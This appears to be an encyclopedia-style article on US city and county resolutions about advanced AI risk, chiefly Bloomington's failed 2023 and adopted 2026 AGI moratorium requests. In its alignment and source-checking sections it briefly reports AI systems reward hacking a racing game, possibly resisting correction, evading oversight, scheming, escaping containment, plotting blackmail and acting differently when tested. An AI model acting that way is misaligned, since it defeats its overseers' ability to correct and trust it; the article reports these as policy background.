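# Local government resolutions on advanced AI risk in the United States and their effect on policy

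## Local resolutions and the AI warnings of 2023

Some city and county councils in the United States have voted on resolutions about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such a resolution formally states the council's view, typically by listing reasons for concern and then asking a higher government, usually Congress or the President, to restrict the most powerful systems. The fullest example is *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the Common Council of Bloomington, a university city in Indiana, passed 9-0 that June. The council members cited open letters and statements that AI researchers, executives and other public figures had signed since March 2023. Those documents have no legal force, and the only part of the resolution that does is an instruction to the city clerk.

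### Resolutions and ordinances

An ordinance is a local law, which the city or county usually enforces with fines. A resolution is "a formal expression of opinion, will, or intent", according to *Taking Action Using Ordinances, Resolutions, Motions, and Proclamations*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington State. *Ordinances and Resolutions*, a web page from the City of Federal Way, Washington, describes resolutions as generally advisory and without the force of city law.

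Ordinances are also harder to pass than resolutions. State law or the city's charter typically requires public notice, a hearing, a set number of votes and publication for an ordinance, and only another ordinance can amend it. A resolution generally takes effect at once and needs no publication. In San Diego, according to the City of San Diego's *City Council Resolutions and Ordinances*, most ordinances go through two hearings about two weeks apart and take effect 30 days after final passage, while a resolution takes effect the day it passes. An ordinance can also need more votes. According to MRSC, many Washington cities let a majority of the members present pass a resolution, but in cities under the state's optional municipal code, an ordinance needs a majority of the whole council. If four members of a seven-member council attend, all four must vote for an ordinance, but three can pass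 a resolution.

So a resolution is easy to pass, and it can leave open questions that a law has to settle. Bloomington's mayor, Kerry Thomson, made this point in November 2026 when she announced her veto of a later ordinance banning superintelligence. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she said that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", and asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them.

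Councils use resolutions for three different purposes, the simplest of which is to state an opinion. In *Resolution 2026-07*, by Zulich and Daily (2026), Bloomington's city council recorded its support for the Monroe County Council's decision not to spend county money on buying a site for a new criminal justice center.

A council can also ask a higher government to act. In 2023 the campaign group World BEYOND War published a template resolution urging the US government to work for a ceasefire in Ukraine. Swanson (2023), who wrote it, warned local campaigners to expect the objection that a national issue is none of the city's business. He answers that the vote takes a moment and costs nothing, and that speaking for residents to higher governments is part of a council member's job, since each member of Congress has more than 650,000 people to represent. A reader who commented on his article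 raised an arguably harder objection, that council members may say they are not experts on Crimea or Donbas and would need weeks to get up to speed. A council voting on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe faces the same difficulty, and experts disagree about that likelihood.

The remaining use is to direct the council's own staff. Such a resolution can have practical effect, though only within city government, and the effect depends largely on how strong its verb is. MRSC lists directing the executive to take a particular action among the ordinary uses of a resolution, but councils often choose softer wording. In March 2026, Bloomington's council voted 9-0 to ask the mayor for a public briefing on the city's automated license-plate cameras (B Square Bulletin, *Bloomington city council adopts resolution on Flock license-plate reader cameras*, 2026). That same month, Berkeley council members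 Bartlett and Tregub proposed a resolution on the city's own use of AI, *The Berkeley Rule* (2026). It would have the city "encourage" its staff to consider ten principles, without requiring them to change their practices.

One text can combine all three. The Bloomington Common Council stated its view of AI risk, urged federal representatives to impose a moratorium, and, in the document's only order, directed the city clerk to send copies to the President, the governor, the state legislature and Indiana's members of Congress.

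Councils use the word "moratorium" in two senses. Bloomington's council requested a moratorium, asking another government to halt something the council could not halt itself. A local moratorium is a temporary stop that a council imposes under its own powers, for example on building permits. In June 2026, Common Dreams reported, Seattle's council voted 9-0 both for a resolution to study the effects of data centers and for a local moratorium that stops construction of new large ones.

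### Where local power comes from

The US Constitution does not mention local governments. Each state decides what its cities and counties may do, and the National League of Cities counts more than fifty separate legal and political situations across the country.

Under Dillon's rule, named after an Iowa judge of the 1860s, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly given it, those that necessarily follow from them, and those indispensable to its purposes. If there is reasonable doubt that it has a power, it does not have it. This slowed local government in the late nineteenth century, when state legislatures met for short sessions every two years and cities had to wait for permission to act. In the early 1900s many states therefore began to adopt home rule, which gives local governments general power over local matters within limits that the state sets.

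Many states use both home rule and Dillon's rule. The Nebraska Legislature (2020), in a guide to local government, counted 31 other states with home rule in their constitutions, but also found that Dillon's rule prevails in a majority of states. According to the guide, Indiana applies Dillon's rule only to townships, so a city like Bloomington starts with fairly broad powers.

Even a city with broad powers can lose one of them through preemption, when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. The Mid-America Regional Council (2024), an association of local governments around Kansas City, describes state preemption as the use of state law to nullify a municipal ordinance or authority, and lists environmental regulation, firearms and labor law as areas where states do this. Federal law can override state and local law in a similar way.

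All of this affects ordinances far more than resolutions. A resolution that only urges Congress to act regulates nobody, so a state law has little to displace. This is one reason a council might start with a resolution when it is worried about a technology that companies develop elsewhere.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, but more precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires that a system "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes testing AI systems with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. By that measure, the paper found current systems narrower than educated humans overall but far ahead of them on some specific tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google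 DeepMind, has set the bar at nearly any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares these and other definitions and criticizes most of them, partly on the ground that a definition must be measurable. This would matter for an ordinance, because an inspector would have to decide whether a given system counts as AGI, but a council that only wants to express alarm can use a looser term.

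Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition, is a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). The usual account is that AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. An AI system that is good enough at AI research helps to build a better system, which is better still at AI research, and so on, perhaps faster than people can follow. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Local texts tend not to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. The Bloomington Common Council, for example, described AGI as a system that would match "and then surpass" human abilities in all domains.

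Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what people intend and value. An example recounted by Brookings shows why this is hard. Developers trained an agent to play a computer racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The developers had specified the wrong goal, and the agent pursued it. The fear is that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction because correction would interfere with that goal.

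Researchers call the bad outcome loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need both the capabilities for this, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a propensity to use them that way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could lose control through sufficient disruption alone, even if no AI gained it. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

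Brookings argued in July 2025 that general intelligence looked remote, that there was still plenty of time to work on alignment, and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had shown more advanced planning, and more ability to undermine oversight, since January 2025. This weakens the argument about timing more than the one about priorities, because one can accept the finding and still think a city council has more urgent work.

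### What the public statements asked for

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

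The open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that the organizers did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The laboratories did not pause, and the letter had called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. That sentence is the important one for local governments. The signatories presumably had national governments in mind, but it gave anyone with a seat on a public body something definite to ask for.

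Two months later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The statement contains no call for a pause, no deadline and no request to any particular government, which probably helps explain how company heads could sign it while their companies kept building AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes a more modest purpose, which was to open up discussion and create common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that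 each person knows that the others know. Local resolutions, if they work at all, may work in much the same way.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023 and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement set no end date, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. It also reports a poll that the Institute, which has a stake in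 the result, released alongside the statement. In that poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

By autumn 2026, concern about advanced AI had spread beyond open letters. KSAT reported that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned the New York City Council about the technology in October, weeks after several chief executives had agreed that AI development needs to slow down; President Trump had called AI fears a "hoax", and Congress had passed little. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had announced a bill to pause the development of more powerful AI, and CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

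### What a statement could change

Bloomington's Dave Rollo, who sponsored both the resolution and the later ban, conceded that the ban was unenforceable for now. But he asked Indiana Public Media to imagine hundreds of cities adopting the same prohibition, and said, "Now you're forcing the topic" (*Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told the same reporters that the ordinance was well intentioned and "likely to accomplish virtually nothing". That criticism would apply even more strongly to a resolution.

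Rollo's theory can be at least partly tested. If he is right, other councils should copy the text, legislators should cite it, and a council that has declared a danger should be more likely to pass a binding measure later. But it is hard to tell what would have happened without the resolution. Members of Congress read the same open letters, polls and news as city council members, so a federal bill that follows a local resolution may not have been influenced by it.

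Older campaigns raise the same problem. Swanson quotes an advocate who credits the nearly 100 American cities that divested from apartheid South Africa with making "the critical difference" to the sanctions law that Congress passed in 1986. They may have done so, but those cities withdrew money, as did 14 states, so the episode is weak evidence about cities that only pass a statement. A bill or hearing record that names a resolution would be some evidence that a statement without legal force can affect policy. So would a difference between places that passed a resolution and similar places that did not.

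## What local governments adopted on AI in 2023

A search of council records and local news found no American city or county that adopted a resolution on existential risk from AI in 2023. The search found only one draft, in Bloomington, which Dave Rollo withdrew after an hour of discussion, according to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. It may have missed an adopted resolution, since small councils pass many that no newspaper reports.

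Local governments adopted other texts on AI in 2023, mostly about how their own employees should use it. Some set rules for staff, others told staff to write rules or promised to protect jobs, and one asked Congress for national standards.

### Rules for employees

In June 2023, the supervisors of Santa Cruz County, California, directed the county's administrative office to write a policy on employees' use of AI. They adopted it unanimously on September 19, Lookout Santa Cruz reported. The board papers, County of Santa Cruz's *County Policy for Employee Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), record more than 33,000 staff sessions with ChatGPT and Google's Bard since May. Only 302 people had used the tools, and a tenth of them had started nearly half of the sessions.

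The policy is four pages long and applies to contractors as well as employees. It bans staff from putting personal information or internal county data into an AI tool, and from using AI for consequential decisions about hiring or benefits. They may use only tools on an approved list, which began with Bard, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and a program called Scribe. Under a weaker provision, members of the public "should" know when they are dealing with an AI tool and have an alternative. Employees must disclose when AI contributed substantially to a document, and the report to the supervisors ends with a note that GPT-4 helped to write it. The policy names no penalties of its own.

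The supervisors expected the rules to become outdated quickly, so they let the county's chief administrator revise the policy without another vote, as long as the changes fit the framework they had approved. They also asked for a progress report by March 26, 2024. The vote changed what employees were told to do, and some work followed from it. Supervisor Zach Friend, who had proposed the policy, later wrote that staff had gone through AI training and begun a first set of pilot programs.

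It also gave the county some standing elsewhere. Friend attended the White House release of President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn, according to the California State Association of Counties article *Santa Cruz County Visits the White House for Landmark Executive Order* (2023). Federal officials had already finished the order by then, so his attendance is evidence that the county had access to the White House, but not that it influenced the order.

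Many cities wrote similar rules without a council vote. Seattle's acting chief technology officer drafted an interim policy in response to growing demand from city departments, according to the city's *CTO Policy Advisory Team on Generative AI Report*. In San Francisco, the City Administrator's Office issued the *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), which cover city employees, volunteers and vendors.

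These policies differ in how closely they supervise staff. Jordan, Pine and Geraghty (2023), in *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI*, compared four of them for the National League of Cities. Boston encouraged its employees to experiment with AI, check the results and disclose their use. San Jose required them to record each use of generative AI on a form. Seattle put all software through its purchasing process, even free products and trials. Because many of these rules came from city managers and technology offices, a count of council votes understates how much local AI policy existed in 2023.

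This approach continued in September 2024, when the supervisors of two more California counties approved policies on their own governments' use of AI (Sonoma County, 2024; Alameda County, 2024).

### Orders to staff and promises about jobs

On December 5, 2023, the Los Angeles County Board of Education and the county's superintendent of schools jointly adopted the Los Angeles County Office of Education resolution *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2023). It gave the superintendent six months to develop "comprehensive guidelines and procedures" for evaluating, piloting, buying and using AI. The resolution lists eleven items to include, among them pilot tests before any districtwide use, contract terms requiring vendors to submit to independent audits, and a process for assessing effects on labor before a school system adopts a tool. The contract terms were to cover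 the county office and 80 school districts.

The order is fairly demanding because it includes a deadline and a list. However, the superintendent, Debra Duardo, had recommended the resolution and signed it, so the board was ordering something she already wanted to do. The adopted text does not give the vote. A search did not find the guidelines, which would have been due in June 2024, though the office may have published them under another name.

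In January 2024, San Mateo County's supervisors voted 5-0 for a resolution by Supervisor Ray Mueller that "affirms the County's commitment to maintaining County jobs" as AI advances, according to the county's *Supervisors Affirm Importance of Maintaining Jobs* (2024). They also directed the County Executive's Office to develop strategies for balancing new technology with keeping the workforce. Mueller cited John Maynard Keynes's warning about "technological unemployment", a period in which technology destroys jobs faster than it creates them. The county also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation.

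The announcement gives no deadline for the strategies and no number of jobs to protect, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the commitment. A search found no later strategy from the County Executive's Office.

Los Angeles council members Imelda Padilla and Bob Blumenfield asked for a report on how the city was using AI and how it could use more. The report was to include ways to ensure that AI would "enhance" city personnel and not replace them, according to Audacy's *Council seeks to incorporate A.I. systems in L.A. city departments*. All fifteen council members voted on December 8 to adopt a committee report on the subject (Los Angeles City Council, 2023). In May 2024, the council amended and adopted another committee report in the same file (Los Angeles City Council, 2024). It took up the city's use of AI again in December 2024. Los Angeles followed up more visibly than San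 Mateo, perhaps because a request for a report gives a council something to put back on its agenda.

### A request for federal standards

*Local Principles for the Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came closer than any other text to asking for controls on AI companies. The National League of Cities, which represents cities' interests in Washington, D.C., adopted this resolution at its City Summit on November 18. The published text does not give the vote.

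One of its clauses calls for a federal rule requiring companies to test AI tools for safety, reliability and security, against valid third-party standards, before releasing them to the public. In one respect this goes further than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, because the testing requirement would be permanent. But it leaves companies free to train any system, and the resolution contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. The harms it lists are to local economies, jobs, cybersecurity and equity, along with scams and disinformation.

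Much of the rest concerns cities as customers of AI companies. The League wanted vendors to disclose what data they had trained their tools on and whether they were using cities' data for further training. It wanted local governments to keep the power to decide how much to use AI in their own operations, including whether to prohibit particular technologies. It also wanted federal money and technical help for local governments.

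The resolution is hard to credit with any federal action on testing, because Biden's order, issued about three weeks earlier, already required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government, as CSAC noted. The League was asking for a stronger version of a policy already under way.

### Two California measures on advanced AI

California state legislators came closer than any of these local bodies to the question Rollo had raised in Bloomington. On May 4, 2023, six weeks after the Institute's open letter, Assemblyman Bill Essayli introduced a joint resolution, AJR 6. If both houses had passed it, the legislature would have urged the federal government to impose an immediate halt of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023), repeats long passages of the letter almost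 word for word. One clause quotes OpenAI on the need for independent review and continues, "We agree. That point is now", where "we" refers to the letter's signatories, not the California legislature.

Essayli's one change was to drop the letter's appeal to the laboratories and address the government directly. *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), from the Office of Assemblyman Bill Essayli, describes the request as a pause in "AI development", but the resolution's text is much narrower and covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

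According to the announcement, a first committee hearing might come within weeks. The Assembly sent the measure to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on May 11, the last action in its legislative history. Open States' *AJR 6* (2023) lists one sponsor and no votes. The record does not explain why the committee did not advance the measure, so the outcome does not show that it considered and rejected a pause.

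Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced ACR 96 that June. It would have expressed the legislature's support for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines that researchers and others drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The principles are general statements about matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but some concern advanced AI directly. Principle 21 says people must plan for and mitigate risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 calls for strict control of systems designed to improve or copy themselves.

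ACR 96 got much further. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the committee approved it 10-0 on July 11 and the full Assembly adopted it 74-0 on August 14. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee on August 23 and took no further recorded action, so the measure failed. (The policy database AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted in November 2024, but the legislative history contradicts this.)

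The Assembly's 74-0 vote for ACR 96, which mentions existential risk, is weaker evidence of concern about that risk than the margin suggests. The measure passed on the consent calendar, which legislatures use to approve uncontroversial items together without debate, and nobody had registered support or opposition. The committee's staff analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction but says that ACR 96 does not specifically address that threat. This is a little odd given Principles 21 and 22, and it suggests that members could vote for the measure without seeing it as a position on extinction.

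The legislature had also endorsed the same principles in 2018. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Senate adopted a nearly identical resolution 39-0 after the Assembly had passed it. Supporters of ACR 96 therefore lost little when it failed.

California completed one AI resolution in 2023, SCR 17, which affirmed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of five principles on matters such as data privacy, algorithmic discrimination and the right to a human alternative. Open States' *SCR 17* (2023) shows that the Assembly passed it on the same day as ACR 96, and SCR 17 took effect on August 23. Hawaii's legislature also adopted a mild resolution that spring, urging Congress to begin a discussion of AI's benefits and risks, according to LegiScan's *HI SCR179* (2023). Of these four state measures, only the one requesting a halt never received a vote. Four cases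 are too few to prove much, but the difference is consistent with legislators finding it easier to endorse principles than to ask for a specific restriction.

### Why local texts were mostly about the government's own use of AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and a majority of Republicans came to favor it. But 57% of officials thought they were unlikely to make AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them, so some who supported regulation may not have seen it as local government's job.

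A county can manage its own staff and spending, so it needs no new legal theory to tell employees not to paste residents' medical records into a chatbot, or to refuse to buy a product that has not passed an audit. Such rules also cost little, at least at first. The Santa Cruz County report put the financial impact of its policy at zero. Hatz and colleagues found that most local AI policies of the period dealt with governments' own use of AI.

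Maine's state government imposed a six-month halt on generative AI in its own agencies, according to Brookings' *Why states and localities are acting on AI*. It could do this because the halt restricted only the state government itself. Essayli's AJR 6 unsuccessfully asked the federal government for a halt of the same length on the training of powerful AI systems.

Pressure from public employees' unions probably helped too, but the evidence for it is weaker. Several of these texts address job protection, and Santa Cruz County's staff planned to introduce their policy to "labor partners" before its official release, but none of the documents from 2023 and early 2024 shows a union asking for a resolution. The clearest evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the city council ordered a study of AI safeguards in April 2025. In *Austin wants to improve its AI policies — and protections* (Moreno-Lozano,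 2025), the president of the city employees' union said his members especially supported the resolution's promise of "no displacement without consultation". His statement doesn't show that the union had secured that promise.

The remaining explanation is that cities have no control over AI laboratories, most of which are elsewhere. This cannot be the full explanation, because local officials do make declarations about dangers they cannot control. In June 2023 the United States Conference of Mayors unanimously adopted a resolution calling for urgent action to avoid nuclear war. It was the eighteenth consecutive year that the conference had adopted such a resolution, according to Mayors for Peace's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Adopts New Resolution* (2023). An organized campaign had been working with mayors on nuclear weapons for years, whereas the AI pause letter was less than three months old.

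## How Bloomington's request for an AGI moratorium failed in 2023 and passed in 2026

In July 2023, Dave Rollo asked Bloomington's city council to urge a federal moratorium on developing AGI, but he withdrew his draft when he probably lacked the votes to pass it. In June 2026, he put nearly the same request to the council in a longer version, and all nine members voted for it. The reasons for the first outcome are much clearer from the surviving records than the reasons for the second.

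### The June speech and the first draft

Rollo raised the subject on June 21, 2023, during the council meeting's time for members' reports. He spoke for eight minutes without a script, according to B Square Bulletin's *If AI is going to kill us all* (2023), an opinion column about the speech. He cited a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone and that a pause in development is not enough. Rollo said he might bring a resolution after the summer break asking US representatives to push for an international moratorium. The official minutes of the Bloomington City Council (2023) cover the speech in one sentence.

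The columnist thought a resolution like that couldn't do much harm and "might do a little bit of good", but was not worth the council attorneys' time. To make the point, the columnist had ChatGPT write one and printed the result. Rollo had no part in that text, though it has the same form as his draft and also asks for a moratorium. When he presented his own text in July, he thanked two council staff members, attorney Stephen Lucas and legal research assistant Abbi Knipstine, for their work on it.

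Resolution 23-13, Bloomington City Council's *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eleven "whereas" clauses giving its reasons, which include job losses and misinformation as well as the danger of superintelligence. Five sections of requests and orders follow. The resolution asks elected officials at every level to understand AI and its hazards. It also asks federal representatives to work out how serious the existential threat from AGI is, impose a moratorium on AGI development, and seek international agreements so that other countries follow the same rules. The fifth section tells the city clerk to send out copies.

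Bloomington City Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* is one page long and makes no recommendation. According to the memo, Rollo expected no direct cost to the city and left federal representatives to decide how a moratorium would work in practice.

### Objections from the university and business figures

About six hours before the council met on July 26, Lucas emailed its members to say that Indiana University, whose main campus is in Bloomington, was worried about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives". B Square Bulletin, which reported the email, called the concerns unspecified.

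It is not obvious how a resolution could have cost the university money. A federal moratorium might have covered some research on campus, but Congress would have had to impose one first. A company or a state legislator might also have decided that Bloomington was hostile to AI and held this against the university. Neither outcome seems likely to follow from one city council's opinion, but a university administrator has little reason to accept even a small risk for a statement that doesn't benefit the university.

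That afternoon John Fernandez, a former mayor, wrote to Rollo and asked him to withdraw the resolution. Fernandez was by then a vice president of The Mill, a local center for start-ups. In their emails, Rollo and Fernandez (2023) hardly argue about whether AI is dangerous. Fernandez agreed that there were real problems to address, but objected that the resolution was "not a good message from the City" while he and others were trying to work more closely with the university's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering. He wrote that the school had a lot of funding for AI research in fields such as health care and climate, and that its staff would gladly talk with council members.

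Rollo replied at 6:15, fifteen minutes before the meeting. He wrote that his resolution was specific to the existential threat from AGI and that developers had to assure alignment with human values before anyone reached superintelligence, and he asked whether Fernandez disagreed. This didn't really address the objection, which was about Bloomington's reputation and would have stood even if Rollo was right about the danger. The draft also wasn't quite as specific as he claimed, since it included clauses on jobs and misinformation.

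The university sent Kirk White, its vice provost for external relations and a former council member, to the meeting, but he did not speak. Jen Pearl, president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation, told the meeting that the city was a hub on an "innovation corridor" running from Indianapolis to a naval warfare center at Crane. She asked what message the community wanted to send, and said Bloomington should work with the university's researchers and show leadership "rather than simply calling for a moratorium".

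### An hour of debate without a vote

According to the July minutes of the Bloomington City Council (2023), Sue Sgambelluri, who was presiding, asked Rollo whether he had consulted the university or local technology businesses. He had not. She also asked how long the moratorium would last and when AI would count as aligned. He said he was unsure but was relying on experts who believed alignment was achievable. Steve Volan asked whether any other local government had passed something similar, and Rollo didn't know of one.

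Jim Sims asked what it could mean to align AI with human values when people had "already been pretty damn cruel to each other". Rollo replied that people were still evolving socially and that building a machine with everyone's welfare in mind would be very difficult. Sims had found a weakness in the draft. The moratorium was to last until someone guaranteed that AI was aligned with human values, but the council had not named those values.

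Three members of the public spoke besides Pearl. Alex Cartwright feared machines taking over decisions. Luke Judd called resolutions a waste of time and this one cherry-picked fear-mongering. Peter Dorfman thought AI could become a powerful tool against people but would never be sentient. He suggested that the city resolve never to use AI trained on discriminatory data for hiring or financial decisions.

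Only Susan Sandberg clearly backed Rollo. She thought a moratorium was necessary and that Bloomington could lead the discussion. Volan and Kate Rosenbarger said they would not support the resolution. Rosenbarger wanted more conversations with local experts first. Volan found the text vague and was more worried about biased decisions by AI than about extinction. He also did not "see this resolution influencing the state enough to take action", since the state's flagship university, normally an ally of the city, had come out against it.

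Isabel Piedmont-Smith was undecided. Sims agreed with the idea but wanted a better text and a role for the university. The minutes record no comments from Matt Flaherty or Ron Smith on the resolution. So Rollo had two firm votes on the nine-member council, including his own.

At 9:33 Rollo moved to withdraw the request. Bloomington City Council's *Memorandum* (2023) records that the motion passed unanimously. That vote doesn't show what members thought of AI, because no member had to vote for or against the moratorium itself. Withdrawing was probably the better choice for Rollo, since a lost vote would have given later opponents a tally to cite.

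The resolution still had at least one supporter outside the council. *Bipartisanship*, a post on a local political blog, made an exception for it despite the blogger's usual opposition to symbolic resolutions. The post replied to Sims that some values are universal, "such as life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness", and that the council should write them down.

### What Rollo rewrote

Rollo returned three years later with Resolution 2026-10. He kept the structure and much of the wording but made two important changes to the requests.

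| Subject | Resolution 23-13 (2023) | Resolution 2026-10 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials at all levels | Understand AI and "its potential hazards" | The same, "including catastrophic risk" |
| Other local governments | No request | Join Bloomington in raising awareness of AGI's dangers and developing "shared democratic safeguards" |
| Federal study | Determine the extent of the existential threat and consider whether humans could control a superintelligent AGI | The same |
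| Federal moratorium on AGI development | "until AGI alignment with human values and well-being is guaranteed" | "unless AGI safety is guaranteed not to present an extinction risk for humanity" |
| International agreements | Work toward shared rules that all countries follow | The same |
| Clerk's copies | State legislature, governor, Indiana's members of Congress, President | The same |

The new condition for ending the moratorium is narrower. An AGI that put millions of people out of work but threatened no one's survival would not have ended the 2023 moratorium, because the company that built it could hardly claim it was aligned with human well-being. The 2026 wording would let the company go ahead. The change also removes most of Sims's difficulty, because people who disagree about values can mostly agree that extinction is bad. No record shows that Rollo changed the wording for this reason.

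He did not change the synopsis at the end of the Bloomington Common Council text, which still describes a moratorium until there is a guarantee that the technology "aligns with human values and well-being". The council's web page on the resolution and local reporters also described the old condition. The council's motion to introduce the resolution called for a reading of the title and synopsis only, so anyone who relied on that reading would have learned the wrong condition.

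The 2026 resolution also asked other local governments to join in, whereas the 2023 version would only have sent the council's opinion to people with more power. This was the first step in the strategy Rollo later described for his ordinance, in which hundreds of cities would adopt the same position.

Rollo also narrowed the argument. He cut the clauses on jobs and misinformation, so the 2026 text really is specific to existential risk, as he had told Fernandez the 2023 text was. He also changed the description of AGI, which in 2023 had included "self-awareness" and abilities exceeding human intelligence "by many orders of magnitude". The 2026 version refers only to matching and then surpassing human abilities, so Dorfman's reply about sentience would no longer apply.

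### How well the reasons match their sources

Rollo dropped three of the preamble's eleven clauses and added ten, bringing the total to eighteen. He also increased the number of footnotes from nine to eighteen. Most of the new material concerns events since the first attempt, including the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He also added the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which had come out two months before the 2023 debate. The footnotes generally cite real, relevant sources, but several clauses make stronger claims than their sources support.

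The final clause matters most, because it cites an AI company in support of the council's request. According to the Bloomington Common Council, Anthropic called on June 5, 2026 for a global pause on developing the most powerful AI systems, for fear that they could escape human control. The footnote cites a story from the news agency AFP headlined "Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development", and the clause is a fair paraphrase of that headline. Indiana Public Media also wrote in *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* that the company "favors a pause".

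The council cited a news story rather than Anthropic's own statement, and there is some reason to think the story's headline overstated Anthropic's position. In a June headline about Anthropic's warning that Claude was building itself faster than expected, Tom's Hardware described a call for the "option" of stopping, which is weaker than a call to stop now. The date the council gave is probably the news story's, since the council also cites a June 4 Axios report on Anthropic's warning that AI could soon help build its own successors. The council could more safely have written that AFP reported that Anthropic had called for a pause. Even a sincere call for a global pause commits a company to little by itself, because the company can keep building until its competitors agree to stop.

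The opening clause has a plainer mistake, which Rollo carried over from 2023. It credits an AI company with finding that "training capabilities" grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 3.43 months. These figures are inconsistent, because at that rate a 300,000-fold increase takes a little over five years, and seven years would give an increase of more than 20 million-fold. The mismatch arises because the footnote leads to an OpenAI post from May 2018, which could not have included data through 2019. The post is also about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, and more compute doesn't translate directly into more capability.

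Two dates are wrong. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on May 30, 2023, not May 20, as the council's own footnote shows, and the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement in October 2025, not September. Rollo also placed the new clauses on those statements between his old clauses on the Institute's 2023 letter and Yudkowsky's response to it. As a result, Yudkowsky's March 2023 article now appears to respond to the 2025 statement.

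Other clauses make stronger claims than their sources appear to support. The council states as fact that developers "do not know how their models work", but cites a Forbes article whose headline reports that experts are split. It also cites a single ZDNET article for five kinds of alarming behavior in tests, including scheming, escaping containment and plotting to blackmail or kill developers. That article's headline covers only the fifth kind, in which models change their behavior when they detect that they are being tested.

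The clause on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, matches its source more closely. The council reports that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 25%, and the Axios headline in the footnote quotes him giving a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly". That phrase covers more than extinction, but the council did not present the figure as an estimate of extinction alone.

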